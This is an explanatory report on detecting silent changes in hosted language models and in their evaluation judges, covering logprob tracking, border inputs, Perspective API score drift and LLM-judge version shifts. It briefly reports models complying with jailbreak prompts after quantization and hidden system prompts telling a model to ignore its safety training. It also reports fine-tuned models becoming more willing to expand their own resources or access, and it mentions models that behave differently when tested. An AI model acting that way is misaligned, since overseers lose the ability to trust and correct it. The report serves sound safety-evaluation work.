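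1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and request one token of output, with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Providers return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. Collect the same number of replies from each period.
3. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest log probability in that list, since its true value can't be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability over the replies from each period.
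5. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, then average these differences over all the tokens.
6. Pool the replies, split them at random into two equal groups and recalculate the result. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

Step 6 is a *permutation test*. If the model hasn't changed, the dates on the replies are arbitrary labels, and shuffling them should make no difference. Suppose two tokens had average log probabilities of −0.50 and −1.20 in November and have −0.62 and −1.05 in December. The absolute differences are 0.12 and 0.15, so the test statistic, their mean, is 0.135. If only three of 1,000 random shuffles reach 0.135, the p-value is 0.003.

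Fine-tuning or rounding usually alters weights throughout the model, which shifts its predictions for almost any prompt. Even the one-letter prompt "x" can therefore reveal a change made for some other purpose. Longer prompts improved detection by only about one percentage point.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. They rated each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

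| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the overall scores don't show which is more sensitive. Logprob tracking is more clearly better at detecting small changes. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra test needed one in 16 to be deleted and Model Equality Testing needed half. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour at GPT-4.1's prices, and a full test requires the evaluator to compare batches collected over many hours.

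Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers for over four months. They compared each day's 24 replies with the next day's, hour by hour, and reported a change only when the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models. Most of the endpoints belonged to companies that host such models, which explains part of the imbalance, but the results still show that public weights don't guarantee a stable service.

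OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes. At the average rate for all providers, they would have had about six, so OpenAI's endpoints were probably more stable than average by this measure.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. With a threshold of 12 standard deviations, few of the 37 changes are likely to be due to chance, but their causes are less clear. On one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same while the tokens attached to them changed, which suggests a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text.

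The main obstacle is access to log probabilities, which only 23% of the responding endpoints returned on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. A provider can also block the test by requiring longer outputs, or defeat it by caching the reply to "x".

### Tests that need only text

Model Equality Testing works with any service that returns text. In its most effective version, it measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates:

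distance = average similarity within the old sample + average similarity within the new sample − 2 × average similarity between the samples

Suppose that, on average, two November answers match at 12 of 50 positions, two December answers also match at 12, and a November answer matches a December answer at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the model hadn't changed, all three averages would be about 12 and the distance would be close to zero. A permutation test can again show whether the distance is larger than chance would produce.

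With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, this test had a median power of 77.4% against reduced precision and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). This is compatible with its AUC of 0.670 in the later benchmark, because that benchmark included much smaller changes. In 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models, using Meta's published weights as the reference. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints gave a different distribution of answers from the reference. Only two of the nine companies running the endpoints had disclosed a practice that could alter the answers. Together.ai reduced numerical precision, and Fireworks used semantic caching.

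Evaluators can't run a closed model's weights, so they need a reference sample of the endpoint's earlier outputs. If nobody saved one, the test can detect only changes that happen after monitoring starts.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, made text-only monitoring much cheaper by using *border inputs*, which are prompts where two or more tokens are almost tied as the most likely output at temperature zero. To find them, the software sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those whose first output token varies.

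This works because of how temperature turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. The odds between two tokens are e^(difference in scores ÷ temperature). Tied scores give even odds, but at a temperature of 0.01, a change that moves them 0.02 apart makes the odds e², or about 7 to 1. If one token had already been a full point ahead, the same change would have had no visible effect.

The method first samples each prompt 50 times. Each later check sends five border inputs, three times each. If two tokens are equally likely, all three samples of a prompt will agree by chance a quarter of the time, but this will happen on all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 checks. The method reached an AUC of 0.90 with hourly checks costing about $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost.

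Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company redirected a Mistral model's name to a different model on 29 January. The method has trouble with models that hide their reasoning, because the first token the user sees is not the first one the model wrote. Border inputs also work best at a low temperature, which some models, such as recent Claude Opus models, don't accept.

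### Alarms that accumulate

Frequent testing can produce many false alarms. If an evaluator tests an unchanged model every hour at the 5% significance level, about 438 of the year's 8,760 tests will raise an alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as *change-point detection*, in which an alarm is raised when a running measure of evidence crosses a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection of a real change.

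One way to set the threshold is to treat the evidence as a gambler's winnings, as in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024). The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each batch that the old and new models' results differ. If they don't, no strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore check as often as desired and raise the alarm at 20 units, without the chance of a false alarm exceeding 5%.

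*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that uses a related method. It sends 800 short requests every few hours, converts the answers into embeddings, and compares them with a baseline. In controlled tests, it detected changes in model, precision and serving software at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

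In December 2025, a system built by Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at Parasail, a hosting company, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. At another host, DeepInfra, nearly every check in November had triggered an alarm. An evaluator can learn little from an alarm at an endpoint like that, because its answers are always changing.

### When a detected change matters for safety

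All of these tests detect changes in a model's answers, but they don't measure whether the model has become more or less safe. After Parasail changed its hardware, the model might still have refused every prompt it refused before. With Kaya's 8-bit models, most replies to harmful prompts changed, but the measured rate of harmful replies stayed about the same.

Small numerical changes to a model can affect its safety, as Kaya's 4-bit models show. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. When Kaya added only half of the 4-bit rounding error to the weights, the model's general predictions barely changed, but it complied 5.8 points less often. A 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B produced more harmful content instead. After a forced compliant opening, the judge found such content in 24.2%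 of its replies, up from 18.0%. Another 4-bit format shifted neither model's results. The size of a numerical change therefore doesn't predict how much refusals will change, or in which direction.

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, found a similar mismatch when they reduced the precision of the KV cache, a model's working memory for the text it is processing. (The KV cache doesn't store finished answers for reuse.) At 4 bits, Mistral-7B's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 3%, but the model complied with 15.2% of the harmful requests it had previously refused. At 3 bits, LLaMA-3.1's perplexity rose far more, but only 1.7% of its refusals became compliance. These percentages leave out prompts that changed from compliance to refusal, so they overstate the net loss of safety if many did. Even so,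 a general quality measure like perplexity would have flagged LLaMA-3.1 rather than Mistral-7B, which lost a larger share of its refusals.

The opposite error is to assume that nothing has changed because logprob tracking detects no change. If a provider adds a filter that blocks requests for phishing emails, the model's reply to "x" stays exactly the same, so logprob tracking would miss the filter even though the failure rate on the bank-email prompt could fall to zero. It would also miss the filter's removal, which would be more dangerous.

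This may have happened with `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. Chauvin and colleagues' logprob monitor detected no change in it between June and December 2025, but Himmelreich's trolley-problem test found a sharp rise in refusals between late 2024 and March 2026. A filter that ignores the letter "x" would explain both results, but so would a change to the model before June or after December.

Text tests with suitable prompts can detect some hidden instructions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three methods on altered open-weight models. All three reliably detected hidden system prompts that told a model to ignore its safety training, but none reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. Failing to detect the 8-bit versions matters less to a safety evaluator if 8-bit rounding affects those models as little as it affected Kaya's models.

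### Testing the behaviour itself

A more direct approach is to compare safety scores instead of text. A test by Richter and colleagues scores each answer from 0 to 1, for toxicity in their main example, and checks whether the distribution of scores has changed. The evaluator can set a tolerance so that shifts too small to matter don't raise an alarm. The researchers removed the safety training from three open-weight models in stages and compared each stage with the original. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time within 2,000 answers. It raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of tests on unchanged models.

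A single safety score can still hide a change that affects only one kind of harm. Suppose phishing requests make up a tenth of a 5,000-sample evaluation, and the failure rate is 8% for every kind of request. If the phishing rate rises to 26% and the others stay the same, the overall rate rises only to 9.8%.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that a model's overall score can stay within the noise while its score on one disposition falls sharply. In a preliminary run, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on subtly harmful medical advice and tested it on seven dispositions, which are stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human oversight. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, within the noise. But the score on self-interest, meaning how often the model declined to expand its own resources or access, fell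 by about 18 points. The largest of several noisy results tends to be exaggerated, so Kaplan repeated the test with new questions. In the repeat test, the fall was 12 points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 17.

Kaplan also measured the instrument's noise with *null tests*, in which the same model answers all the questions twice, so any difference between the two sets is due to chance. On self-interest, the two scores typically differed by about three points, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in two of 40 tests, as expected. Kaplan then calculated the smallest change that the instrument would detect 80% of the time. With 30 questions in six wordings each, this was about three points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 for the noisier models and settings. For harmful requests, with only 35 questions, it was between 11 and 23 points. An evaluator who finds no significant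 change on such a small set can't rule out that the failure rate has risen from 8% to 15%.

Turning reasoning on or off made a larger difference than any of this noise. When three-quarters of the medical training data was harmful, Qwen's self-interest score was 1.2 points below that of a model trained on correct advice if reasoning was on, and 30.4 points below if it was off. A hosted model that stops reasoning at low effort, as Huang observed with Claude Sonnet 4.6, might therefore show tendencies that earlier tests missed. Kaplan's study tested two small open-weight models that were altered on purpose, not closed models or provider updates.

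The table compares the methods. Costs are in different units because the studies measured different things.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Sensitivity | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Log probabilities | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | Can detect a single step of fine-tuning | Filters that ignore "x"; changes that appear only after the first token |
| Model Equality Testing | Text, with a reference sample | Under $1 per audit | 77.4% median power against reduced precision and watermarks | Very small changes; filters that the prompts don't trigger |
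| Border inputs | Text, with low temperature and a visible first token | $2.20 a year for hourly checks | AUC of 0.90, including very small changes | Hidden reasoning; filters that ignore short prompts |
| Stability Monitor | Text | 800 short requests per check | Most tested changes found at the next check | Slow to notice small changes in temperature; hard to interpret on unstable endpoints |
| Richter and colleagues' test | Text and a scorer | Hundreds to thousands of scored answers | Almost 80% for the least altered Llama versions | Behaviour that the score doesn't measure |
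| Kaplan's instrument | Text and a judge | 180 prompts per tendency, each run twice | About 3 to 11 points on self-interest | Tendencies with no questions; models that behave differently when tested |

The cheap tests can run continuously, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest starting a fuller investigation when one of them raises an alarm. A filter can change without setting off an alarm, so the evaluator also needs to send some harmful prompts on a regular schedule. Abraham and Bucknall point out that detecting a change is a separate problem from learning what changed, which usually depends on the provider disclosing it.

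Tests that compare safety scores also depend on the scorer staying the same. Kaplan argues that a judge's mistakes largely cancel if it makes the same ones before and after the change. Richter and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API, itself a hosted classifier. If the API's scoring had changed between the two sets of answers, their test could have flagged an unchanged target model.

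## The Perspective API: stored toxicity scores from a judge that changed

Perspective API is a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores how toxic a text is. Its scoring changed, often without notice, while researchers kept comparing new scores with stored ones. Several research groups had published their texts along with the scores, so others could rescore the same texts and see how much the scores had changed. This is probably the best-documented case of stored verdicts staying in use after the judge changed.

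### What Perspective scored

A user sends Perspective a short text and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes toxic language as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that would probably make someone leave a discussion. The service also scores other attributes, such as threats and profanity. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers including the New York Times used it on readers' comments.

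*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reports that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set in which half the texts were toxic. If the scores are accurate on that set, a text in it that scores 0.9 has a 90% chance of being toxic, or odds of 9 to 1. In a collection where only 2% of texts are toxic, the same score gives odds of 9 × 2/98, which is a chance of about 16%. Anyone who picks high-scoring sentences out of ordinary web text will therefore pick many harmless ones.

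Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, picked sentences by score because toxic text is rare. They took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range, cut each sentence in half, and had Perspective score both halves. The first half became a prompt, which counted as toxic if it scored above 0.5. To test a model, they had it continue each prompt 25 times and sent the continuations to Perspective. They then reported two figures, separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts:

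- *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over the prompts.
- *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. For GPT-3 it was 87% after toxic prompts and 50% after non-toxic ones.

Everyone who downloads the dataset also gets the prompt scores from 2020, so the benchmark itself contains stored verdicts.

HELM, a Stanford benchmark described in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), uses 1,000 of these prompts with five continuations each. Its main toxicity metric is the *toxic fraction*, the share of continuations that Perspective classes as toxic. HELM's developers chose Perspective over newer detectors because other researchers had studied Perspective's limitations closely. They add models over time and keep the earlier results, so the scores in one table can come from different months. They also released every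 model's answers so others could check whether the conclusions depended on the detector.

### The same prompts in 2020 and 2023

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts texts with Perspective in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*.

| | Scored before September 2020 | Scored in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 21,744 | 11,676 |
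| Non-toxic prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Average prompt score | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | About 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46%. (Pozzobon and colleagues report 49%, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure, but the counts work out to 46%.) About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

Many of the 10,000 prompts were never toxic. The score for a prompt about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The newer version also caught swear words inside longer words, raising the score for a prompt containing "assloads" from 0.14 to 0.60.

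One known update falls between the two dates. *Critical Perspectives* (Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins, 2023) refers to a new Perspective model that reads text character by character, which Jigsaw's researchers described in 2022. Such a model could well spot a swear word inside a longer word, but Pozzobon and colleagues didn't trace the shift to a particular update.

The 46% probably overstates how much more lenient Perspective became on ordinary text. Gehman and colleagues selected sentences by their scores under the old version, so they collected an unusual number of its false alarms, which almost any better judge would have scored lower. But selection can't explain the whole change, because scores also fell for continuations written by GPT-3 and other models, and nobody had selected those continuations by score.

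Perspective's attributes did not all change by the same amount. In *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023) measured the results of one method for making GPT-2 less toxic before and after a Perspective update. The toxicity rate hardly changed, from 39.5% to 39.4%, while the severe toxicity rate fell from 36.5% to 5.1% and the threat rate from 11.5% to 3.5%. Even if they generated new text for the second measurement, chance could hardly explain a sevenfold fall in one attribute while another stayed level. An evaluator who re-checked only toxicity would have kept a stored severe toxicity rate about seven times the new one.

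### How HELM's ranking changed

Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored HELM's stored answers in April 2023, less than six months after HELM became public. The toxic fraction changed for 13 of the 37 models, which produced 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's `text-curie-001` fell from 10.7% to 9.0% and moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first is least toxic. One of Microsoft's models stayed at 9.6% but dropped two places because other models had moved past it.

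Re-scoring left the results for HELM's most recently added models unchanged but mostly lowered the older results. The original rankings therefore depended partly on when HELM had added each model.

Re-scoring mostly changed the ranks in the middle and lower part of the table. Afterward, the models from 17th to 34th place all had toxic fractions between 8.3% and 10.1%. With 5,000 independent answers per model, the standard error of each rate would be about 0.4 percentage points, so many of those ranks were unreliable even before the judge changed. The least toxic models stayed near the top, so someone looking for the safest model would probably have made the same choice from either table. A choice between two mid-table models might have depended on which table was used.

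Even with one version of the judge, HELM's figures aren't comparable with those in papers that follow the original method. Perspective scores the whole text and also parts of it. Gehman and colleagues used the whole-text score, and HELM uses the score of the first part. HELM also counts identical toxic continuations once but still divides by five, so a model that writes the same toxic continuation five times gets 20% on that prompt instead of 100%. AIMS's *RealToxicityPrompts*, a page in a Stanford database that redistributes HELM's results for 42 models, warns that results from five continuations per prompt can't be compared with results from 25. Anyone who uses HELM's results also needs to know when Perspective scored each model.

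### Old prompt labels with new answer scores

Researchers often score a model's new answers with the current version of Perspective but keep the prompt scores that came with the dataset. They therefore sort prompts into toxic and non-toxic using scores from 2020, then judge the answers by today's standard. Pozzobon and colleagues found that this makes models look less toxic than when prompts and answers are scored at the same time.

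In HELM's results for `luminous-base`, an Aleph Alpha model, rescoring the model's answers did not change the fraction scored as toxic. Rescoring the prompts then raised that fraction from 4.1% to 5.5% for answers to toxic prompts, and from 1.1% to 1.2% for answers to non-toxic ones.

Both rates can rise even when the answers and their scores are the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes something toxic after 80% of the 12,000 prompts that both versions of the judge call toxic, 50% of the 10,000 that only the old version calls toxic, and 30% of the other 77,000.

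| | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt labels | 66% | 30% | 38% |
| New prompt labels | 80% | 32% | 38% |

The new labels move the middle 10,000 prompts from the toxic group to the non-toxic group. Their rate is below the toxic group's average but above the non-toxic group's, so both group rates go up while the overall rate stays at 38%. An evaluator who has kept the old labels can avoid the problem by reporting the overall rate or by rescoring the prompts along with the answers.

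### Baselines with inherited scores

Researchers have to compare a new method for making a model less toxic with older ones. Copying the older methods' published scores is easier than running those methods again, but the scores come from an earlier version of the judge.

Suppose an older method scored 30% in 2021 and a new one scores 24% in 2022, so the new method appears to be six points better. If the 2022 judge scores the older method's stored texts at 25%, five of those six points came from the change in the judge.

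UDDIA is a 2022 method that adjusts a model's word choices as it writes. Its developers took their baseline results from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the texts with a single version of Perspective, months after UDDIA was published, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain such a large change.

UDDIA's score improved, but its position relative to most of the older methods got worse. DAPT, an older method that trains a model further on non-toxic text, improved its relative position. Pozzobon and colleagues showed this by rescaling each set of scores so that the least toxic method got 0 and the most toxic got 1. Part of the published comparison therefore depended on when Perspective had scored each method, but the rescaling doesn't show that UDDIA had no real advantage.

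### Why a toxicity judge has to change

Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain Perspective. People invent new slurs and coded insults, which an unchanged model would keep scoring as harmless. Early versions also scored "I am a gay man" as toxic because it names an identity, and freezing the model would have kept that error in every later evaluation.

The texts being judged change too. Perspective learned from comments on Wikipedia and news sites. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) questions whether its scores mean much for model-written text that differs from those comments in length, topic or style. Gehman and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2020, when their own judgements agreed with Perspective on 88% of web documents but only 80% of GPT-2's outputs. Each sample had 100 texts, so the gap could be chance. Still, models now write very differently from GPT-2, so a judge that worked on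 the old outputs may need retraining for the new ones.

Users couldn't pin a version of Perspective, and Jigsaw published no full record of its changes. It announced some of them in an online group but warned that it couldn't cover every update. Jigsaw could have kept the old version available alongside the new one. Evaluators could then have scored the same answers with both and compared this year's model with last year's under either standard.

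When API versions aren't pinned, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the scoring date with every result and rescore old texts before comparing them with new ones. If the old texts aren't available, they advise treating their scores as out of date. For benchmarks like HELM, they suggest rescoring a control set with Perspective each time a model is added.

### The closure and the archive

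Perspective will soon stop producing new scores. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced, demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen, and it wants to work on other problems. It stopped handling requests for access and larger quotas in February.

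Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training text in 29. If a developer removes everything Perspective flags from a model's training text, the model may do well when it is evaluated with Perspective, because the same mistakes occur in both the filtering and the evaluation.

To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues sent 77 public datasets to Perspective between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and published the scores for 5.9 million texts. The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, so researchers can compare its 2020 and 2026 scores text by text. They could also run a later classifier on the archived texts, see where it disagrees with the archived scores, and estimate which of its scores corresponds to Perspective's 0.5.

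Perspective has no public version number, so the archive records the time of each request instead. Jigsaw could have updated the model during those 14 weeks. The archive includes two German-language datasets twice, with each copy scored separately. If Hartmann and colleagues scored the copies on different days, a difference between the scores would reveal a change, though only in how Perspective handles German.

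The archive can't score an answer that a model writes in 2027. It also can't recover the versions of Perspective behind results from 2021 or 2023, so many published scores will stay impossible to check. Someone could train a classifier on the archived texts to imitate Perspective, but it would be a new judge with its own errors, and after December nobody could test it against the original on new answers. OpenAI's free moderation classifier could also change without a change of name, since users call it through the alias `omni-moderation-latest`. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open-weight classifiers, which a user can keep unchanged.

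The archive also omits the scored texts. Hartmann and colleagues published only identifiers for them, partly to respect the datasets' licences and partly to avoid spreading abusive language. Users have to fetch each text from its original source, and some social media posts will have disappeared.

Evaluators can usually keep their own target model's answers. These are more useful than the scores, because any future judge can score them and the text can't be recovered from a score alone. Pozzobon and colleagues could measure the change in Perspective only because other researchers had released their models' answers. Many of those answers are still public in Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges*, so anyone can rescore them. If evaluators also keep scores, numerical scores are more useful than the label "toxic", because a later reader may want a different threshold.

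Evaluators who still have access to Perspective can rescore all their stored answers within the same few days, but only until the end of December. This won't make the verdicts correct, but old and new models will be scored by nearly the same version of the judge.

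## What happens to verdicts when a language-model judge is replaced

Unlike Perspective's users, who couldn't choose which version scored their texts, evaluators who use a language model as the judge can usually choose the version, at least until the provider retires it. Most of them will eventually switch to a newer judge, and their new verdicts will then come from a different model than their stored ones. To see what the switch changed, they first need to know how much verdicts vary when the judge stays the same.

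### How often a judge disagrees with itself

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had four judges evaluate the same stored answers ten times each at temperature zero. The service reported the same version of each judge throughout. On Arena-Hard, the judge compares a model's answer with a fixed reference answer and picks the better one or declares a tie. On MT-Bench, it scores each answer from 1 to 10. The table shows how often two evaluations disagreed.

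| Judge | Arena-Hard: different verdict | MT-Bench: different leader between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | 14.71% |

The two columns measure different things. The MT-Bench figure is how often a re-run changed which of two models scored higher on a prompt, including changes to or from a tie. Sonnet 4.6 was more consistent than Sonnet 4.5 on Arena-Hard but less consistent on MT-Bench, so an evaluator can't assume that a judge's consistency on one task holds on another.

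Gemini changed its verdict at least once in ten readings on 12.5% of Arena-Hard items. For those items, any two readings of the same item disagreed about 40% of the time. A single cached verdict doesn't show whether its item is one of them.

Suppose a judge always labels 150 of 5,000 stored generations "complied", labels another 500 "complied" half the time, and always labels the rest "refused". Every run reports about 400 failures, or 8%, give or take half a percentage point. But if the evaluator judges everything a second time, about 125 of the first 400 failures (nearly a third) become refusals, and about 125 other generations become failures. The cached failure rate is therefore reliable, but the cached list of failures is much less so, which matters if a developer uses the list to decide what to fix.

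Ayyagari also found that totals were steadier than single verdicts. Gemini ranked the same five models at the top of Arena-Hard in every run, but Sonnet 4.5's top three differed in more than half of all pairs of runs because some models were nearly tied.

These rates may be too low, because Ayyagari did nothing to stop the provider from caching the judges' replies. The provider can't have cached every reply, because some verdicts changed. But if it returned stored replies for some of the repeats, the judges are less consistent than they look, and caching could explain part of Haiku's consistency. Ayyagari recommends at least five readings per item, with provider caching turned off. An evaluator who stores the count, such as "complied in two of five readings", can later identify borderline items.

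Calling the same judge several times and taking the majority vote makes a verdict steadier but not much more accurate. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested this with one small judge in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. Its accuracy was 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five, because it mostly made the same mistakes on each call.

### Three ways a judge can change

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge as a measuring function:

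score = g(w · z + b)

Here z is the judge's assessment of a text on several criteria, w is the weight it gives to each criterion, and b is a constant. The function g converts the total into a score that increases with the total. A new version of the judge can change b, w or g, and each change has a different remedy.

If only b changes, the judge becomes stricter or more lenient about everything, but the texts stay in the same order. The evaluator can fix this by calibrating the scores, which means finding a conversion from old to new.

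If a new judge weights the criteria differently, the order of the texts can change. Suppose two judges rate phishing emails on practical detail and malicious tone, and both give email A 4 for detail and 2 for tone, and email B 2 for detail and 4 for tone. The old judge weights the criteria equally, so both emails total 6. The new judge counts detail twice, so A totals 10 and B totals 8. No formula can convert the old totals into the new ones, because it would have to turn 6 into both 10 and 8.

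If g becomes flat, the judge gives the same score to texts that used to get different ones. Converting that score into another number can't separate the texts again.

Zhang and Yang tested three pairs of open-weight judges on 348 research proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions. Human reviewers had already rated the proposals' soundness and identified flaws. Each judge's weights stayed fixed, so any lasting difference came from the change of version. The table gives average changes and gaps in standard deviations. The order column gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

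| Replacement | Average change in score | Gap between sound and flawed proposals | Agreement on order (τ) | Main kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 0.61 | Shifted scale |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly by chance | 1.00 → 3.92 | 0.51 | Changed order |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 0.18 | Lost discrimination |

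The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Someone who checked only the average would have concluded that the judge had become slightly more lenient, not that it had stopped working. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in its scores, and the judge could still tell good work from bad on a code-review task. The failure therefore came from the combination of model, prompt and task, and testing the judge on another task would not have revealed it.

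Some of the disagreement over order was ordinary re-run variation. Zhang and Yang ran each judge on the proposals twice, and the two rankings agreed with τ between 0.68 and 0.82 for the Qwen and Gemma judges. The old and new versions agreed less than that in both families. Switching to the new version replaced 34% to 52% of the proposals in the old judge's top 30%, 12 to 35 percentage points more than re-running the same judge did. An evaluator who sends the highest-scoring answers to human reviewers could therefore send a quite different set after changing judges.

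### What calibration repairs

Qwen comes closest to a pure shift in scale. Calibrating with a straight line fitted on 40 randomly chosen proposals typically removed about three-quarters of its average gap, but even a line fitted on the full pool explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual scores moved. Much of that variation was noise. When Zhang and Yang measured each proposal's change twice, the two measurements had a correlation of only 0.25, so no conversion could have explained much of it.

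Gemma's changes were more repeatable, with a correlation of 0.81. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, so shifting every score by a constant can't correct both changes. A sloped line accounted for less than 8% of the variation, probably because the old scores were a poor guide to which proposals were weak.

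Poorly chosen calibration texts can widen the gap between judges. Zhang and Yang first fitted the conversion for Gemma on 24 proposals that the old judge had scored only between 6 and 8. When they applied it to other proposals, the average gap grew from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations.

### An audit of about 200 calls

Before a new judge scores anything important, Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls. Their set has 48 proposals, of which 12 are sound, 12 are flawed and 24 are ordinary submissions. The evaluator asks three questions in this order:

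1. Has the judge lost discrimination? If more than half of its scores fall on one value, or the gap between sound and flawed items is below 0.30 standard deviations, don't use it.
2. Has the order changed? If the two versions agree with each other less than either agrees with its own re-run, score everything again with the new judge or keep the old one.
3. Has the scale shifted? If the versions put more than 10% of items on different sides of the pass mark, calibrate.

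The first question needs both of its tests because the new Mistral judge's gap of 0.24 was very close to the limit. When the 48 proposals were randomly resampled, the gap fell below the limit only about half the time, whereas the judge's repeated score was easy to spot.

Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, then tried the audit on two new pairs of hosted judges. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the 48 proposals, and the two disagreed on whether 12.5% of them met the pass mark. The audit's recommendation was to calibrate. On 220 further proposals, the two disagreed on 33%, and calibration reduced this to 19%. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than V4 Flash, and the recommendation was again to calibrate.

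But in these trials they applied only the thresholds for the gap and the pass mark. Applying the second question would have changed the result for GPT, because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 agreed on the order with τ of 0.85 on comparable single readings, while their re-runs agreed with τ of 0.89 and 0.92. The Qwen, Gemma and Mistral pairs fail the same test. If they had followed the audit step by step, none of the four pairs with published re-runs would have reached calibration.

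An evaluator who still has the stored generations can avoid the problem by re-scoring them all with the new judge, which cost about $33 for 5,000 short answers in the earlier example. Calibration is mainly useful when the generations are gone or the old scores come from someone else's publication. The audit is still worth running first, because a judge like the new Mistral would replace usable verdicts with useless ones.

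### Are newer judges stricter, or better?

Three other studies compared judges on fixed texts. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Yang and colleagues used four datasets with human or reference labels and measured accuracy instead of strictness.

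| Study | Stricter? | Better? |
|---|---|---|
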